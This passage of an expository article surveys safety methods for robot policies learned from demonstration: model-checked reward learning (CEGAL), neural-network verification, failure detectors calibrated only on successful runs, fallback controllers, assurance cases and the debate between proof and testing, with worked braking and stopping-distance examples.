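The formula means that the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps must be at most $p^*$. A probabilistic model checker calculates this probability from a model that lists every state and the chance of each move. The learning algorithm, CEGAL, works in a loop:

1. Infer a reward from the demonstrations and compute the best policy for that reward.
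2. Check the policy. If it meets the requirement, add it to a set of accepted policies.
3. If it fails, generate a counterexample, which is a small set of unsafe runs whose combined probability exceeds $p^*$.
4. Look for a new reward that favours the expert's behaviour and penalises the behaviour in the counterexamples, then repeat.

In step 4, the algorithm chooses reward weights $\omega$ to make the smallest value of

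$$\omega \cdot \big[\,k(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_c)\,\big]$$

as large as possible. Here $\mu_E$ holds the expert's average features, $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\tilde\pi}$ those of accepted policies, and $\mu_c$ those of a counterexample. With $k = 1$, this is plain imitation. Each rejection lowers $k$, which gives the counterexamples more weight.

With $p^*$ set to 5%, the learned policy had a 4.2% chance of entering an unsafe cell, compared with 24.6% for the expert. Zhou and Li also tested CEGAL on two standard control problems, using 2,000 safe demonstrations for each. In one, a cart has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. In the other, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 66 steps, without speeding near the edges.

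| Policy | Pole: chance of violation | Pole: steps balanced | Car: chance of violation | Car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without checks | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Never arrived |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | Never arrived |

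A checker tests a policy only against the requirement as written. For the pole, a state was unsafe only if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. The safest policy met this requirement by letting the pole fall near the centre. If a fallen pole could hurt someone, the requirement was wrong, and checking the policy against it would not reveal the mistake.

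Zhou and Li also treated the real dynamics as unknown, so they calculated the chance of a violation from a model built from sampled data. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately that model matches the real dynamics. They did run the pole policies 5,000 times in the simulator, but they used those runs to measure how long the pole stayed up.

Model checking gets slower as the number of states grows. One check took 1.4 seconds for a grid with 64 cells and 22.9 seconds for one with 4,096. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a newer tool, COOL-MC, that avoids some of this work. It starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, and adds only the states that could follow. Storm, the model checker COOL-MC uses, can also calculate the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve. This lets engineers distinguish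 a bad policy from an impossible task, such as stopping a car that starts 15 metres from a wall at 20 m/s.

Counterexamples can also come from simulation, which doesn't require a list of states. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) samples starting states and disturbances, and adds to the training set any scenario in which the policy breaks a safety limit or performs too poorly. The retrained policy must pass a fresh round of verification, and the statistical guarantee covers only the final policy that passes.

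The requirement can begin as demonstrations instead of a formula. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), people moved their own arms around a stationary robot arm to show which distances felt nearly dangerous, and the method learned a barrier from those states. Like staged violations, these demonstrations cover only the dangers that someone thinks to show.

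### Checking one decision or a whole run

Many robots have continuous inputs, so a program can't check their states one by one. Verifiers for neural networks instead check a whole range of inputs at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates tools that check a single decision from those that check what happens over time.

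Suppose a car is 35 metres from a wall at 20 m/s and has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. Its sensor might report any distance from 33 to 37 metres. A verifier passes the whole interval through the network and calculates that the policy brakes at between 3.9 and 5.1 m/s². This result is inconclusive, because the policy might brake too gently for some reading, or the calculated range might be wider than the true one. The verifier then splits the interval at 35 metres and checks each half. If the lower bound rises to 4 or more in both halves, the policy is safe for every reading in the interval. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

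Marzari and colleagues consider tools that check single decisions the most mature, but a policy can pass every check and still cause an accident as small errors build up. Checking whole runs requires known dynamics, or at least a conservative approximation of them. The calculated set of possible states also tends to widen with each step, until it includes crashes that could never happen.

With a control barrier function, checking single decisions is enough to establish that the whole run is safe, provided every permitted action satisfies the barrier inequality. But when the barrier is itself a neural network, someone has to verify it too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such certificates move the work of verification instead of removing it.

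Some tools map the region of inputs for which a policy acts unsafely, which could help a team decide where to request more demonstrations. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find this region, while a method that combines bounds with sampling took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of it. The faster method's map is useful for debugging, but it can't support a safety guarantee because it leaves out almost a tenth of the unsafe region.

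The comparison used small, fully connected networks that choose from a short list of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained robot policies that have between 550 million and 6 billion parameters and use transformers. Marzari and colleagues list transformers among the open problems, partly because transformer calculations don't fit the piecewise-linear form that many verifiers assume. Pretrained policies, which can learn from the fewest demonstrations, are therefore among the hardest to verify directly.

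### Models and sensors with known limits

A proof about a braking car replaces the question "Will it crash?" with questions about its assumptions. If the proof is correct, a crash can happen only when at least one assumption is false, so

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{weak brakes}) + P(\text{large sensor error}) + P(\text{any other broken assumption}).$$

Engineers can estimate the first term without causing any crashes. Suppose the proof assumes that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². If 299 random test stops all meet this figure, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops under the same conditions would fall short. They also learn how large the margin is, and the assumption looks much safer if the weakest stop delivered 7.5 m/s² than if it delivered 6.1.

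A probabilistic model is harder to validate because errors accumulate. If the predicted distribution of the next state is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the predicted chance of failure over $T$ steps can be off by as much as $T\epsilon$. Keeping this error to one percentage point over the pole's 200 steps requires $\epsilon = 0.00005$. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one transition probability that accurately, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 million samples. This is a worst case, and errors often partly cancel, but a model checker's output of 0.04% still needs an error range before anyone relies on it.

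Sensor errors are also difficult to bound. A limit such as "wrong by at most 2 metres" makes sense when the camera detects a wall but misjudges its distance, but there is no useful limit when the camera misses the wall completely. A proof that allows for a 2-metre error doesn't cover that case, and a filter can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its input.

A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one obstacle in a million. But if some condition blinds both sensors to one obstacle in 10,000, they will both miss at least one in 10,000, however good each sensor is otherwise. Engineers therefore need evidence about shared causes of failure as well as each sensor's accuracy.

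The third term in the inequality covers everything the engineers forgot, so they can't design specific tests for it. They can look for the resulting failures in broad testing or try to detect them while the robot is working.

### Detectors trained on successful runs

A failure detector monitors a running policy and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Several recent detectors learn only from successful runs, so a team can build one from data it already has.

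*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a two-stage method. First, a network learns to score each moment of a run, with low scores when the robot's observations resemble the successful demonstrations. Conformal prediction then uses further successful runs to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of the task. When a robot drops the part it is carrying, for example, the score usually jumps above the threshold.

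Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures use whichever scoring method did best in each setting. A team that has no failures to test on can't know which method to choose.

#### What the threshold guarantees

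*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its alarm only on safe runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The same is true of any alarm calibrated this way.

According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), even the limit on false alarms doesn't strictly hold in use, because sensors drift, hardware wears and operators change their behaviour. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its alarm level as approximate because it leaves out the correction for a small calibration set. That correction matters when there are few calibration runs. With ten, the lowest false-alarm level that conformal prediction can guarantee is about 9%.

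In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, the detector flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones, when the towel started out crumpled or was a new colour. They point out that the successful runs in these changed conditions were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but a team can do that only after it knows the setting has changed.

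#### Later detectors

Römer and colleagues look for disagreement between two copies of a policy rather than for unfamiliar observations. They fine-tune the copies on the same data in different orders. Each copy produces an action by gradually turning random noise into a command, and the detector measures how much the two differ during this process. An unfamiliar object in the background affects the measurement only if it makes the copies disagree about what to do.

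*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares what the camera shows with what the robot's recent commands should have produced. It tests this on four surgery-related tasks, with one camera on the robot's wrist and another fixed in place.

| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
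| Römer and colleagues: disagreement | About 63% | 19% |
| Xu and colleagues' score, same tests | About 70% | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Xu and colleagues' score, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |

The first two detection rates follow from the published balanced accuracies, 72% and 64%, if these cover the same runs as the false-alarm rates. If so, Römer and colleagues' detector has the higher balanced accuracy because it interrupts fewer successful runs, although it misses more failures. That may suit a warehouse, where each false alarm delays work, better than an operating theatre.

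Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures, but they deliberately caused 230 of those, for example by opening the gripper or blurring the image. The detector caught 98.7% of the deliberate failures and 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced on its own. If a policy fails in 5% of runs and the detector catches 87.8% of the failures, 0.6% of all runs still contain an undetected failure. The threshold for each task came from 19 successful runs, which limits false alarms to 5% on average, but each threshold still had about a 14% chance of interrupting more than one successful run in ten.

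All these detectors learn what task success looks like, so if a successful run includes a near miss, they learn to treat the near miss as normal.

### Stopping in time

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the wrist-camera alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens, but 3.44 seconds when the robot started from an unfamiliar arrangement. An alarm counted as a detection even if it came too late to help.

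The longer a robot takes to react, the more space people need. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s towards a person who approaches at 1.5 m/s, and the arm brakes at 2 m/s². With a simple proximity sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm and the person together cover 0.64 metres before the arm stops. With a one-second delay, they cover 2.4 metres. A learned detector may therefore be good at catching a failed grasp but too slow to prevent a collision.

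Speed limits give slow detectors more time and reduce the harm from the failures they miss. A 10 kg mass has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. A limit enforced outside the learned policy works no matter how badly the policy behaves. But a knife can cause serious injury at low speed, so a safe limit depends on what the robot is holding.

A fallback controller takes over when continuing would be dangerous. It can be much simpler than the learned policy, since it only has to reach a safe state. For the car, "brake at 6 m/s² until stationary" is simple enough to verify. From 20 m/s, this takes 33.3 metres, and a 0.1-second switching delay adds 2 more. If a separate monitor switches to the fallback 35.3 metres from a visible, stationary wall, the learned policy can't make the car hit it, provided the brakes and the distance measurement are as good as assumed.

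This monitor checks only whether the fallback can still work, not whether the learned policy is failing, so it is easier to verify than a detector of strange behaviour. Using it reduces performance somewhat, because a good driver could safely start braking later.

#### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping is often safe for an arm on a factory bench, but a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. Braking gently from 30 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, and reaching the hard shoulder may also require a lane change. During this time, the fallback has to steer and detect other traffic. If a camera failure triggered the fallback, it needs another working sensor to do this.

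A walking robot falls over if its motors switch off mid-stride, and it has little time to react. If a robot with its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground starts at rest, 1 centimetre off balance, and does nothing to correct this, it is about 11 centimetres off balance after 0.98 seconds. By then its centre of mass may be beyond the edge of its foot. The fallback therefore has to include a balance controller that can finish the step and lower the robot to the ground, and such a controller is much harder to verify than a brake.

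It isn't obvious what counts as safe for a surgical robot. An arm that freezes won't swing into anything, but it may leave a needle in tissue. Huang and colleagues' system raises an alarm but doesn't attempt a recovery, so someone has to decide what to do next.

The same problem affects CEGAL, which must start from a safe policy. In the grid example, staying in the first cell was a safe policy. If a machine can't stay safe by doing nothing, engineers have to design a safe controller before learning can start.

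### Standards and the finished task

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. In the braking example, the smaller claims would cover the brakes, the distance sensor, the switching delay and the kinds of obstacle the car may meet. This structure makes it easier to see which claims lack evidence.

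*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) examined how this kind of assessment fits robots that learn from demonstration. Factories traditionally kept people safe by putting robots behind barriers, so engineers had to show only that the barrier worked. A robot that shares a workspace with people needs a more detailed assessment. Under ISO/TS 15066, then in preparation as guidance for such robots, experts would identify the hazards of each task and set limits such as the maximum speed and the minimum distance from a person. The guidance also called for systems that track people and detect contact quickly.

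This procedure assumes that the hardware, workspace and task are final before anyone uses the robot. That assumption fails when a worker teaches the robot a new task after the assessment. Eder and colleagues concluded that some of the safety assurance would have to happen while the robot operates, with monitors that continuously compare its behaviour with stated requirements and block violations. Checking during operation is also easier in one respect, because the monitor examines only what the robot is doing, not everything it might do.

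Even if the demonstration has been assessed, the learned behaviour must be assessed too, since the two can differ. Eder and colleagues cite a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration but succeeded with a quite different hand motion, because its hand and grip differed from the person's.

A factory could reduce the conflict by assessing a range of tasks in advance. For example, it could allow workers to teach any movement within a marked area, below 0.25 m/s and with blunt objects under 1 kg. If separate, verified equipment enforces the area and speed limits, a new demonstration within them doesn't invalidate that part of the assessment. The robot can't enforce the rule about blunt objects unless it can recognise them, so following that rule still depends on the worker.

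### What an hourly failure rate covers

Engineers often rate a protective function by its expected number of dangerous failures per hour. For example, a system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close might be rated at one dangerous failure per million hours. A collision of the kind it guards against then happens only if the policy moves the arm dangerously and the system fails to stop it. Even if the policy moves the arm towards people ten times an hour, the first such collision should take about a million hours on average.

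The rating is useful because it doesn't depend on the policy, but this also means it can't be used to judge how good the policy is. The rating would stay the same if a team replaced the policy with a much worse one. To show by testing alone that the policy itself causes a dangerous movement less than once per million hours, the team would need about three million hours without one, or roughly 340 years of continuous operation.

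The rating also doesn't cover harm the function wasn't designed to prevent. The stop may work perfectly while the arm drops a pan of boiling water on someone outside the protected area. If engineers set the stopping distance too short, the arm can hit a person even though the stop worked as specified.

### Proof or testing

On one view, only verified components should count towards a safety claim. Eder and colleagues come close to it when they argue that the makers of a dependable system must be able to demonstrate that it is sound, which restricts them to technologies that are easy to verify. On this view, the learned policy can be as complicated as its designers like, and they can retrain it without repeating the proof, because a simple monitor and fallback keep people safe.

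The approach works best when simple equipment, such as a proximity sensor, can detect the danger. But to distinguish a child from a cardboard box, or a knife from a spoon, the monitor usually needs its own learned model, and the safety claim then depends on a model that nobody has fully verified.

The opposing view is that a proof about a simplified model gives less assurance than wide testing of the real machine, because a test includes worn tyres, reflections, software delays and everything else the model leaves out. The pole experiment supports this concern, since its violation rates came from a model with no stated error range. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that most verification methods assume an accurate model of the dynamics, which may not be available for real systems. But they argue that testing alone can't rule out failures in rare conditions, and the large number of trials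 needed to show a very low failure rate supports their argument.

The dispute depends on whether a proof's assumptions are easier to test than the absence of accidents. Assumptions about brakes are easier to test, because a few hundred measured stops can support a proof that covers every combination of speed and distance, including many that no test driver has tried. If a proof assumes that "the camera always recognises a person", it saves little testing, because confirming the assumption requires testing the camera with a huge variety of people, clothes, postures and lighting.

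For the arm that unloads a dishwasher, a team could reasonably prove that the robot stays within its speed limit and stopping distance, and test whether it recognises hands and sharp objects. Varied tests in real kitchens might also reveal that steam from the open door blinds the camera, which would break an unstated assumption of the proof.
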